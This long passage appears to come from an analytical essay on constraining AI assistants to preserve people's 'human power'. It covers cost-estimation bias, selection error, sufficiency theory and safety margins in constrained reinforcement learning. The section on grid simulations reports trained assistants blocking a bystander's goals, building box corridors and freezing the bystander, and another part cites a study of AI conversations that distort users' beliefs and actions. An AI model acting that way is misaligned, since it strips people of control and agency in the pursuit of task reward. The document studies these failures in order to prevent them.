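Their remedy was to train several cost networks, four or six depending on the task, on the same data but from different starting weights. The agent used an upper confidence bound, which is the average of the networks' estimates plus k times their standard deviation. The bound is higher where the estimates differ more, so an action whose cost is poorly known no longer appears low-cost. With k = 2, the bound mostly stayed above the true cost in the two example tasks, and the agent kept to the limit better.

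The complete method adds a technique for steadier training and uses k = 0.5 on most tasks. With k = 0, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks where a robot must reach the right button without hitting anything, the agent never settled within the limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward. As training went on, the networks' estimates grew closer together and the bound moved down towards the true cost, so the agent gave up less reward for safety.

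The bound can be too low, which matters for human power. On one of the button tasks, costs are rare, so the networks had little data to learn from, and early in training the bound did not exceed the true cost. Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors they don't share, so it won't reveal a danger that all of them have missed.

The bias also appears in methods that learn from fresh data, so it can't be due only to SAC-Lag's reuse of data from earlier versions of its policy, which makes its estimates less accurate. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods: CPO, which handles the limit directly and changes its policy in small steps, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier with techniques from control engineering. They compared the networks' estimates with average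 costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in every environment they compared. Dangerous states therefore looked safe, and the agents entered them in pursuit of high rewards.

Gao and colleagues then tried to correct the bias with a method called MICE. It stores dangerous states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to any state that resembles them, then reduces this added cost if the estimates become too high. They tested it on four tasks in which a simulated robot navigates and four in which it runs under a speed limit. Each run lasted 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, with six random seeds per method. MICE brought the estimates close to the true costs and substantially reduced violations, and its rewards were mostly similar to or better than those of the other methods.

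Simpler corrections worked less well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a fixed constant, the reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They also trained two cost networks and used the higher estimate. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated.

Neither study measured human power, and both compared estimated costs with true ones only for simulated robots, where the costs are simple things such as collisions or excess speed. The arithmetic behind the bias applies to any quantity that an agent estimates with noise and then optimizes, so there is good reason to expect the bias in estimates of human power too. These experiments can't show how large it would be in an office. The simulator supplied the exact cost of every step, but Gao and colleagues warn that real costs may be noisy.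 Researchers also can't rerun the same office 1,000 times to find out how many goals a worker could have attained.

### Errors peculiar to human power

On a given day the worker pursues perhaps one goal out of eight, and the result gives little evidence of whether the worker could have attained the other seven. The assistant has to estimate that from its model of the worker, which can be wrong.

The simplest estimation error is to assume that people never make mistakes. The worker in Heitzig and Potham's menu example is about twenty times as likely to pick the intended item as any other single item. With 8 items on the menu, this worker picks the intended one 74% of the time, which gives them 2.1 bits of power with ζ = 2 and no delay. An assistant that assumes the worker is faultless will calculate 3 bits and conclude that the menu meets a floor of 3 bits. With 64 items, the worker succeeds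 only 24% of the time and has 1.9 bits, but the assistant calculates 6. This worker's power never exceeds about 2.4 bits on any menu, so no menu meets the floor, even though the assistant will conclude that every menu with eight or more items does.

An error of this kind always overstates the worker's power, and the overstatement grows with the length of the menu. If long menus do little to hinder the task, the assistant will offer them consistently, not just when random errors happen to favor them.

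Some options that a worker formally has can rarely be used. The worker may have the right to book a room that a senior colleague always takes, or to borrow equipment with the signature of a manager who is never in. Suppose the assistant leaves the worker eight such rights and counts them all as certain, but six of them succeed only 10% of the time. The true sum is 2 + 6 × 0.1² = 2.06, so the worker has about 1 bit of power, not the 3 bits the assistant calculates. The formula would give the right result if the assistant knew the real probabilities. But options that people can rarely use also interfere least with the task, so an assistant that meets the floor with as little interference as possible will keep those and take away the rest.

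The measure also depends on how finely the model distinguishes between goals. If the model treats "a meeting room at ten" and "a meeting room at five past ten" as two goals, and splits every other goal in the same way, measured power rises by one bit although the worker has gained nothing of value. Four useful goals then count as eight, which is enough to meet the floor.

Heitzig and Potham warn that how the world model is trained, how detailed it is and which goals are chosen could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. This could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. They also give model error as a reason for their AI not to maximize human power too hard, since these errors will make some actions seem to empower people when they don't.

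A model can come to overstate the worker's power without anyone intending it. Suppose a single training process adjusts both the assistant's plans and its model of the worker, and scores the result by task reward. At a floor of 3 bits the shadow price is 6 points per bit, so any change that makes the model overstate the worker's power by a tenth of a bit gains about 0.6 points, and training will favour it. If designers instead train the model separately, and score it only on how well it predicts what people do, training no longer rewards overstatement. Selection among plans still favours overestimates, because the model still makes errors and the assistant searches for the plan that earns most.

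### When error does little harm

Selection favors overestimated plans only when the errors differ from plan to plan. If the assistant overestimates every plan by half a bit, the error gives it no reason to prefer one to another. The worker still ends up at 2.5 bits, but anyone who finds the error in one plan can correct it in all of them. If the plans share only a fraction λ of the variance of their errors, the selection error is √(1 − λ) times what it would be with independent errors. *Decision System Engineering* uses a factor of the same form. With λ = ¾ and 100 plans to choose from, the worker loses 0.63 bits on average, compared with 1.25 if the errors were independent.

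Repeated measurement also helps if the errors are independent. Averaging 25 measurements of every plan reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 bits to 0.1. The best of 100 plans then leaves the worker with 2.75 bits, or 6.7 goals, which is much closer to the floor of 8. Averaging does not make a shortfall less likely, because the worker avoids one only if all 100 estimates are too low.

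*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) discusses decisions that minimize an average cost over past data. As the amount of data grows, the chance that the chosen decision looks better than it is does not fall to zero. The chance of being wrong by more than a fixed amount does fall, typically at an exponential rate, but more slowly when the set of possible decisions is more complex. More data can therefore protect the worker from large shortfalls, but an AI with a more complex set of possible plans will need more of it. Collecting more data does not correct a mistake that recurs every time, such as assuming that the worker never makes errors.

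An easier safeguard is to measure only the chosen plan again, by an independent method. In the ten-plan case, the second estimate will average 2.23 bits and expose the shortfall. This works as long as the assistant can't try again after failing, which would make the check part of the selection. A plan that truly leaves 2.23 bits has about a 6% chance of passing a check with the same standard deviation, so an assistant that keeps submitting similar plans will get one through after about sixteen attempts on average.

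Finally, an assistant could adjust its estimates to allow for selection. *The optimizer's curse* does this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical of similar options, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose plans of a certain kind typically leave people 2 bits of power, and vary around that figure by as much as the assistant's errors do. An estimate of 3 bits should then count as 2.5, and a plan would need a raw estimate of 4 bits to count as 3. The reward can also help reveal overestimates. In the office example, a plan that truly leaves 3 bits earns 91 points, so if a plan seems to leave 3 bits but earns 97, the assistant has almost certainly overestimated how much power it leaves people.

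If the assumptions about what is typical are right, this correction removes selection error completely, however many plans there are. The assistant would then adjust its plan until the corrected estimate was 3 bits. The worker would have 3 bits on average, with a 50% chance of having less.

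## The view that a hard floor is enough

A designer could accept that the office assistant will take the worker down to 3 bits and still see no reason to change the design. On this view, the worker has lost 56 attainable goals but had no right to any of them, because the designer set the floor at the amount of control the worker was entitled to and the assistant did not go below it. The view is strongest if the assistant measures human power correctly, so we assume for now that the worker really does keep 3 bits.

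### Having enough

The most similar view in political philosophy is the doctrine of sufficiency, which Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1987 as an alternative to economic equality. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough money. If everyone had enough, he wrote, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others" (quoted in Timmer, 2021, *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*). He held that people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have.

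The doctrine fits the office example quite well, because the employer owns the rooms and equipment, and perhaps eight attainable goals, or 3 bits, cover everything the worker needs to do the job. The worker has no grounds for complaint just because a colleague can still attain twenty goals. If 3 bits is enough, an assistant that leaves the worker at that level wrongs no one.

Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* splits the doctrine of sufficiency into two claims. The positive thesis is that it matters whether people live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain other principles don't apply above the threshold, including equality and priority (the principle that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is). Casal objects to the negative thesis. Deveaux's *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's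 Harms* (2017) quotes her as arguing that the doctrine fails to show that the distribution of extra resources stops mattering once everyone has enough. Suppose one worker has 3 bits, another has 6, and a spare room could give either of them a little more. Both have enough, but it doesn't follow that it makes no difference who gets the room. According to a 2007 blog post, *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but can't replace them.

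Casal (2024) still writes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* that a doctrine combining both theses "faces decisive objections" when applied within a single generation. Some philosophers still defend the negative thesis, but others have kept the threshold and dropped the indifference to what happens above it. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that once people have enough, the reasons for benefiting them further change in kind. Timmer defines sufficiency as giving priority, either absolute or weighted, to benefits below the threshold, and leaves open which principle governs benefits above it. Shields's and Timmer's versions both support a floor, but neither requires an AI to treat everything above it as worthless.

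Frankfurt's own version doesn't require that either. He was writing about whether some people have more than others, and someone can think that unimportant and still prefer that everybody has more. He also wrote, in a passage that Shields quotes, that having enough relates to "meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit". An AI with a competing task turns the standard into a limit, because it leaves people with no more control than the standard requires.

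A sufficiency rule can produce a similar result without any such task. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, considers a society that gives no weight to small benefits above the threshold when it could relieve suffering below it. Rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below the threshold. The society must then spend everything it can spare on harder and harder cases, and nobody can consume anything above the threshold. A personal floor for every worker could do the same in an office. If one worker's building has hardly any rooms, the assistant may have to reduce all the other workers to their floors to bring that worker up to 3 bits. The lost options would at least go to somebody who has too few, whereas in the original office example they go to the task.

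The sufficiency view also depends on a threshold above which losing control does no harm, and Deveaux describes evidence that such a threshold may be hard to find. The Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, who all earned well above the poverty line. The first study began in 1967 and covered more than 18,000 people. Heart disease was three times as common among men in the lower grades as among men in the highest grade, and smoking, obesity and similar factors explained only about a third of the variation in deaths from it. The researchers attributed the poorer health of the lower grades to chronic stress and a weaker sense of control. An 18-year Finnish study found that unpredictability at work mattered more than lack of say over decisions.

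These are correlations, and a sense of control over one's job isn't a count of attainable goals. Still, they concern control at work among people who had enough by most standards. A defender of the hard floor can reply that the floor should be higher. That works if there is a level above which losing some control does no harm, but Deveaux reports that health differences run across the whole income scale, including the middle and upper classes. If control follows the same pattern, any floor below the worker's original 6 bits would allow some harm.

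A floor in bits is also hard to justify, and Casal's later article helps explain why. She thinks thresholds make most sense for needs, because a need can be fully met. A hungry person who has eaten enough has no use for more food. Any threshold tends to look arbitrary on a scale with no natural stopping point, such as resources or welfare. Human power is also such a scale, and the formula gives no reason to choose 3 bits over 2.9. To justify the floor, someone would probably have to first identify particular things the worker must be able to do, such as meeting a client in private, and then check that the eight remaining goals include them.

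### What surplus costs

The second argument for a hard floor is that leaving people surplus control lowers the assistant's score. The assistant scores 27 points fewer when it leaves the worker with all 6 bits than when it leaves 3. If those points stand for patients seen or repairs finished, somebody goes without help so that the worker can keep options that may never matter.

Safe reinforcement learning treats an unused cost budget in much the same way. Fan and colleagues, whose theorem puts the best permitted policy at the limit, also estimate what an agent gives up by stopping short of it. If an agent uses a fraction β of its unused budget, and reward and cost rise together, then for small changes

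gain in reward ≈ β × (d − J_c) × k

where d − J_c is the unused budget and k is the reward the agent gains per unit of extra cost. For the office assistant at 4 bits, using half of the budget means taking away half a bit. The formula puts the gain at about 4 points, slightly above the true 3.75. Fan and colleagues don't think that every policy below the limit loses reward, since reward and cost may not rise together. But the training method they propose deliberately pushes cost up when the agent is below its limit, and they describe this as reducing conservatism.

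This reasoning is sound for the problem as they define it, in which losses below the limit don't count. The dispute is about whether this holds for human power. If the worker's fourth bit has some value, taking it away is a loss that the formula leaves out, and the real gain is less than 3.75 points.

Yang and colleagues tried an objective that weighted the user and the bystander equally, which gives some evidence of who loses out. It reduced the user's reward, as the argument predicts, but significantly raised the bystander's. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant might be better aligned with society's values, depending on whose interests it ought to serve.

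### A line that people can check

The case for the hard floor is stronger on practical grounds. Managers can put a rule such as "No worker may have fewer than eight attainable goals" in a contract, workers can understand it, and an auditor can check each person and determine, yes or no, whether the assistant has broken it.

Suppose an assistant has no floor but earns 2 extra points for every bit of control it leaves the worker. It will leave 1 bit, or two attainable goals. A weight of 6 points per bit would bring the worker back to 3 bits, but only while the value of the task stays the same. If that value doubles and the weight doesn't change, the assistant will cut the worker to 1.5 bits. A floor of 3 bits holds however valuable the task becomes. This is probably the best reason to want some kind of floor for an AI whose future tasks the designer can't foresee.

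This argument supports having a floor, but it leaves open what the AI should do above it. An audit that checks only the floor would also give the same passing result to an office where every worker has dropped from 64 goals to 8 as to one where nobody has lost anything.

### How often the floor would bind

Defenders of a hard floor can also argue that most tasks may never reduce people's control to the minimum. If so, the exceptions hardly justify a more complicated design.

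The grid simulations by Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this view. Each layout in their Disempower-Grid collection has 25 squares, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each score a point for reaching a goal, and are then given a new goal somewhere else. In one version the assistant earns reward for the user's empowerment, and in the other for working out the user's goal and helping the user reach it. The researchers measured how much a person's choice of move affected where that person stood three steps later, and added this up over the episode.

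They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. The bystander had less influence than with a random assistant in the following shares of them:

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
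| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants sometimes did less harm. For assistants trained on the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that with more ways to help the user, the assistant had less need to get in the bystander's way. The ability to freeze people had opposite effects depending on the objective. An assistant trying to get the user to a particular goal seems to have treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. Empowerment was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so freezing the bystander gained the assistant little. The two objectives gave significantly different results only in the bottom two rows, where the assistants could do the most.

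The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which such behaviour adds up to a net loss. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander η more times than a random assistant would, and the bystander loses at least δ bits each time. The bystander ends up worse off if η × δ exceeds everything they gain from the assistant's other behaviour. Ten extra actions of this kind at 0.2 bits each would outweigh any gains below 2 bits. Because the loss depends on how often the assistant takes these opportunities, the same room can be harmless under one objective and harmful under another.

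None of these assistants had a floor. If the designer had set each bystander's floor at the influence they would have had alongside a random assistant, it would have ruled out what the trained assistants did in 27% to 96% of layouts. The percentages don't show how often a lower floor would have constrained the assistants, because a layout counted as disempowering whether the bystander lost a little influence or nearly all of it.

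There are also reasons not to apply the rates to an office. The program that made the layouts surrounded the user with boxes so that the assistant would have something to do, and 25 squares leave little room for three agents to keep out of one another's way. The program did try to keep the remaining boxes off the bystander's route, though, which should have reduced conflict. The bottom row is probably measured against a lower standard than the others, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander. The simulated bystanders also never learned to avoid the assistant or complain about it, as real colleagues would.

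The existing data from real use measure something else. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered if the conversation left them with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. Another AI model read the conversations and rated the risk of each. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, signs that such distortion had happened in 0.048%, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. The last two figures are probably too low, since people who regret following the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

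These small numbers don't measure people's options, so they offer a defender of the hard floor less support than they might seem to. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from lost capacity with the example of someone who has an AI draft a public comment that misstates their position. That person could still have written their own comment, so they have lost no capacity. In the office example, they might have all 6 bits and still count as disempowered. A worker who can no longer book a room would appear in the data only if the loss came up in a conversation.

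The study does suggest that no single rate will settle the matter. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% in software development. Users also gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trains an assistant on user approval could therefore reward it for a kind of disempowerment without knowing it. The floor may well be a frequent constraint on an AI that manages people's time and a rare one on an AI that writes code, but so far nobody has measured either.

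### What the view has to assume

A hard floor is enough only if the measure of human power is accurate. If selection error leaves the worker with 1.75 bits of power while the assistant reports 3, the worker has less than the minimum the sufficiency doctrine requires.

The floor must also be above the level at which losing control starts to harm people. Designers who are unsure where that level is can set the floor higher, but the office loses 16 points if the floor moves from 3 bits to 5, and 27 points if it moves to 6, which leaves no surplus.

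The hardest assumption to accept is that control above the floor has no value. Suppose the assistant finds one plan that leaves the worker with 6 bits and earns 90.9 points, and another that leaves 3 bits and earns 91. If both meet the hard floor, it must choose the second. Someone who thinks that is the right choice has to believe that the 56 extra goals the worker could reach under the first plan are worth less than a tenth of a point.

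## The view that the floor needs a margin

If measurement error takes people below the floor, a designer can have the assistant aim higher. To make sure that the worker keeps 3 bits of power, the designer requires every plan to leave an estimated 3 bits plus a margin, m:

estimated power ≥ 3 + m

With a margin, the assistant still leaves the worker at the permitted minimum, but that minimum is higher. If the margin is 0.82 bits, the best permitted plan leaves the worker an estimated 3.82 bits, and the assistant still gets no reward for leaving more (changing that would take a surplus bonus, a reward for power above the floor). The worker doesn't need the extra 0.82 bits, which are there to absorb errors in the estimate. In the earlier case of a single kind of plan, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, half of all workers ended up below the floor. With the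 margin, 5% do, and the average shortfall among those below the floor drops from 0.4 bits to about 0.2.

### Three sizes of margin

The worker falls below the floor when the assistant overestimates their power by more than the margin. The right margin therefore depends on how large the overestimates get and how often the designer will tolerate a shortfall. The figures below are for a 5% risk of a shortfall and a fixed standard deviation, σ, of 0.5 bits.

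The simplest rule sets the margin to a multiple of the standard deviation, m = kσ, much as Wu and colleagues' agents add k times the disagreement between their cost networks. Engineers often use k = 2, because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its average. That gives a margin of 1 bit. This is slightly more than the worker needs, because half of the remaining 5% of estimates are underestimates, which leave the worker with more power than the floor requires.

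Counting only the overestimates gives the normal margin. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so

m = 1.645σ = 0.82 bits

A designer who doesn't trust the bell curve can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation. For errors that average zero, it limits the chance of an overestimate of m or more:

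P(overestimate ≥ m) ≤ σ² / (σ² + m²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted risk ε and solving for m gives

m = σ√(1/ε − 1)

With ε = 0.05, the square root is √19, or 4.36, and the margin is 2.18 bits. The margin is this large because the inequality has to allow for very lopsided errors. For example, an assistant that underestimates the worker's power by 0.11 bits in 95% of cases and overestimates it by 2.18 bits in the other 5% has an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. With any smaller margin, that assistant would fail 5% of the time, and a slightly different assistant would fail more often.

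| Rule | Margin | Estimated power required | Task reward | Risk if errors are normal | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 bits | 3 bits | 91 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Normal | 0.82 bits | 3.82 bits | 85.4 | 5% | 27% |
| Two standard deviations | 1 bit | 4 bits | 84 | 2.3% | 20% |
| Cantelli | 2.18 bits | 5.18 bits | 73.2 | under 0.001% | 5% |

The rewards are for plans whose estimates are correct. The normal margin raises the line from 8 attainable goals to about 14, and the Cantelli margin raises it to about 36, out of the worker's original 64.

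### What a margin costs

For a small margin, the shadow price gives the cost. At a floor of 3 bits the price is 6 points per bit, so a margin of m costs about 6m points. The exact cost in the office is

(3 + m)² − 9 = 6m + m²

The normal margin leads to a loss of 5.6 points, compared with a first estimate of 4.9. The Cantelli margin leads to a loss of 17.8, compared with 13.1. The first estimates are too low because the loss per bit grows as the line rises, reaching 7.6 points at 3.82 bits and 10.4 at 5.18.

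Sometimes there is more than one valid shadow price. Suppose the reward curve had a kink at exactly 3 bits, so that the assistant gained reward at 5 points per bit just below that level and lost it at 8 points per bit just above. Any multiplier from 5 to 8 would satisfy the conditions for an optimum. Bertsekas (2004), in *Lagrange Multipliers with Optimal Sensitivity Properties in Constrained Optimization*, proves that the smallest multiplier, here 5, gives the best rate of improvement per unit of violation. A margin raises the floor, so a designer calculating how much reward it gives up should use 8.

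The main objection to a margin is that people get less help. Every office loses the 5.6 points, including those where the assistant underestimated the worker's power and the worker was never at risk. Better measurement reduces this loss. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 bits to 0.25, the normal margin falls to 0.41 bits and the reward rises to 88.4.

Chemical engineers have been making this trade for decades and call the margin "back-off". According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the most profitable steady state of a chemical plant generally lies where several limits meet, and operators have to move away from it because disturbances would push the plant past those limits. In *Economic back-off selection based on optimal multivariable controller*, Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad analyze an evaporator that boils off solvent to concentrate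 a liquid to at least 35%. Running exactly at 35% would earn $693.41 an hour, and the multiplier on that limit is about $229 an hour per percentage point. Allowing for 10% variation in the feed and the cooling water, at a 95% confidence level, reduces the hourly profit by $58.65, to $634.76. The limit on steam pressure needs no back-off because the operators set the pressure directly. Similarly, if the office assistant can guarantee the worker a room by reserving it, that option needs no margin. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad also choose the plant's controller and its back-off together, since a controller that keeps the concentration steadier lets the plant run closer to the limit.

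A designer can also size a margin by trial. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) tightens a controller's limits to cover disturbances, estimation errors and differences between the model and the real plant, and chooses the amounts through a formal validation step. In the basic case, if a margin passes 59 independent trials without a breach, a designer can be 95% confident that the risk of a breach is below 5%. For human power, each trial has to measure how much power somebody really had, which is hard outside a simulation.

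### The Cantelli margin in trained agents

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, built the Cantelli margin into a training method called Canary. Their agents must keep the total cost of a run, C, within a limit ℓ in all but a fraction ε of runs. If C has average μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality guarantees this whenever

ℓ − μ ≥ σ√(1/ε − 1)

They used a risk of 2%, for which the square root is exactly 7, so the average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit. Here σ measures how much cost varies from run to run, which corresponds to the variation between the worker's busy and quiet days, not to errors in the assistant's estimates.

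One could instead train the agent to reduce how often runs exceed the limit, but it would have few breaches to learn from. At a 2% risk, only about two runs in a hundred contain one, and that number falls as the permitted risk shrinks. The average and standard deviation use every run that has any cost, though this advantage disappears if most runs have none.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments, training 30 agents in each from different random seeds. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target past hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen grid and is penalized for each visit to an icy tile. The table shows averages over the second half of training and includes, for comparison, an agent trained by a standard method without any limit.

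| Environment | Canary: runs over the limit | Canary: seeds within the 2% risk | Canary: reward | No limit: runs over the limit | No limit: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2% | 30 of 30 | 81 | 69% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 1.1% | 26 of 30 | 4.0 | 51% | 69 |
| IcyLake | 1.6% | 26 of 30 | 0.67 | 31% | 1.0 |

In total, 82 of the 90 agents stayed within the permitted risk. The next-best method, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of runs, did as well in PointGoal, but only 16 of its 30 agents stayed within the permitted risk in IcyLake and none did in EcoAnt.

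Safety greatly reduced reward, and some of that loss was unnecessary. In EcoAnt, a method that limits the breach rate directly earned 203 points, two and a half times as much as Canary. It went over the limit in 3% of runs, which is more than the designers allowed, but Canary's 0.2% is only a tenth of the allowed rate. Tangri and Calliess trace this excess caution to two sources. The first, which they call inequality slack, comes from the margin itself, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and real distributions are rarely that bad. The second, optimizer slack, comes from training, when an agent settles on a policy more cautious than even the margin requires.

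In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all the slack came from the conservatism of the Cantelli inequality. No agent reached the seven standard deviations that its training required. The typical distance was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, but the required margin was so generous that the breach rate stayed below 2% for most seeds. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 agents settled inside the Cantelli limit, so they gave up reward both because the inequality is conservative and because they kept more margin than it required.

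These results are also evidence against the smaller margin, which assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, breaches should have occurred in about one run in a billion in EcoAnt, where the margin was 6.1 standard deviations, and one in ten million in PointGoal, where it was 5.0. The actual rates were about two million times higher in EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher in PointGoal. Nobody has measured the distribution of errors in estimates of human power, so the 5% risk in the office example could also be badly wrong.

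Canary's guarantee also has a gap because it treats the average and standard deviation of the cost as known. Tangri and Calliess point out that their worst-case bound doesn't account for errors in estimating these values.

### Margins and large searches

All three margins assume that the assistant has one plan to adjust. With many to choose from, selection error soon defeats the normal margin. If each of n equally good plans has a 5% chance of being overestimated by more than 0.82 bits, and the errors are independent, then the chance that at least one of them is overestimated by that much is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the assistant will choose such a plan if one exists. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the margin must be large enough for all n errors to stay below it with 95% probability:

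Φ(m/σ)ⁿ = 0.95

Here Φ(x) is again the probability that a normal error is less than x standard deviations.

| Equally good plans | Risk with a 0.82-bit margin | Margin for a 5% risk | Worker's average true power with that margin | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.82 bits | 3.82 bits | 85.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.28 bits | 3.51 bits | 87.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.64 bits | 3.39 bits | 88.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.94 bits | 3.32 bits | 89.0 |

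With a thousand plans and the 0.82-bit margin, the assistant reports 3.82 bits, but the worker ends up with 2.2 on average. A margin of 1.94 bits would keep the worker above the floor, and it reduces the reward less than one might expect. The assistant then reports 4.94 bits for the plan it picks, but overestimation uses up most of the margin, so the worker really has 3.32 bits. The assistant earns 89 points.

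It is hard to know n, because a thousand plans that share most of their errors may count as only ten. In that case, a margin meant for a thousand would leave the worker with about 4.2 bits and the assistant with 83 points. If the designer instead underestimates n, the worker loses the protection.

If the errors turn out to be normal, the Cantelli margin of 2.18 bits keeps the risk under 5% for nearly 8,000 independent plans. But a designer who chose it because the distribution was unknown can't count on that. Without knowing how the errors are distributed or related, the designer has to divide the 5% risk among the plans. With just two plans, each gets 2.5%, and the margin rises to 3.12 bits. Every plan must then leave the worker an estimated 6.12 bits, but the worker only had 6 to begin with, so no plan satisfies the rule, including leaving everything alone.

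### Starting from a safe policy

An assistant in that position needs a default. Leaving the worker's options untouched is a good candidate if the designer already knows that this keeps the worker above 3 bits. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves how much an agent can achieve from such a starting point. The agent acts in a constrained Markov decision process whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are unknown. It starts with one strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit, and the value of that expected cost.

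The agent learns over many episodes of H steps each. For every action in every state, it averages the costs it has seen and adds an allowance for what it doesn't know yet:

allowance = (1 + HS) × √(Z/N)

S is the number of states, N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term that grows as the designer demands more certainty. The allowance shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. At first the allowances are so large that no policy looks safe, so the agent follows the safe policy and collects data. Once the padded estimate of the safe policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, other policies start to qualify. From then on, the agent chooses the qualifying policy with the most promising reward.

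With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent never follows a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, even while learning. The total reward it loses compared with the best permitted policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

The proof also covers searches over many policies. The agent estimates the costs and transitions of individual actions, then calculates the cost of every policy from one table of these estimates. If every estimate is within its allowance, every policy that qualifies is truly within the limit, however many the agent compares. The margin therefore grows with the number of states and actions the agent must learn about, not with the number of policies it can build from them.

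The guarantee requires a very cautious margin. In a toy office with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula keeps the assistant on the safe policy for more than 20 million episodes. This assumes that the limit is 5, the safe policy has zero cost and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Real applications would need a much less conservative margin. The guarantee also applies to expected cost, so an individual run can still go badly.

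A known safe policy also gives an upper bound on the loss from a margin. In the office, the assistant can meet any average margin m of up to 3 bits by following the untouched 6-bit plan in a fraction m/3 of runs and the 3-bit plan in the rest. This loses 9 points per bit of margin. The best plan can't do worse, so the loss is between 6m and 9m points. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to bound the reward their agents lose to a margin, and their bound, like this one, gets worse as the safe policy gets closer to the limit.

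However, a safe policy may be hard to find when the floor is on people's options. Even doing nothing can leave someone below the floor, for instance if the worker has come to rely on the assistant to book every room.

### Margins that shrink during learning

As an agent gathers data, its errors get smaller, and a fixed margin becomes wasteful. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, reduce the margin in proportion to √(ln t / t), where t is the number of steps so far. The agent breaks the limit if the margin shrinks before its estimates are good enough, and gives up reward unnecessarily if the margin shrinks too slowly. The "zero" in the title means that the total violation stays bounded however long the agent runs, so the average per step goes to zero, but the agent may still break the limit early in training.

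Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that knows a safe policy exists but not which one it is. In their total, good episodes offset bad ones, so a worker with 2 bits on Monday and 4 bits on Tuesday would show no violation of a 3-bit floor. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the shortfalls, so Monday's missing bit stays in the total.

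That stricter count requires the margin to shrink more slowly. In FlexDOME, the method of Zuo and colleagues, the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t now counts episodes, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. The agent's errors shrink at least as fast, and after an initial period the margin covers them. Total violation then stays nearly constant however long training lasts, whereas under earlier methods with comparable guarantees for the final policy, it grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The drawback is that the total reward lost over T episodes grows as T^(5/6), much faster than the square-root growth that Liu and colleagues achieve under their more lenient count.

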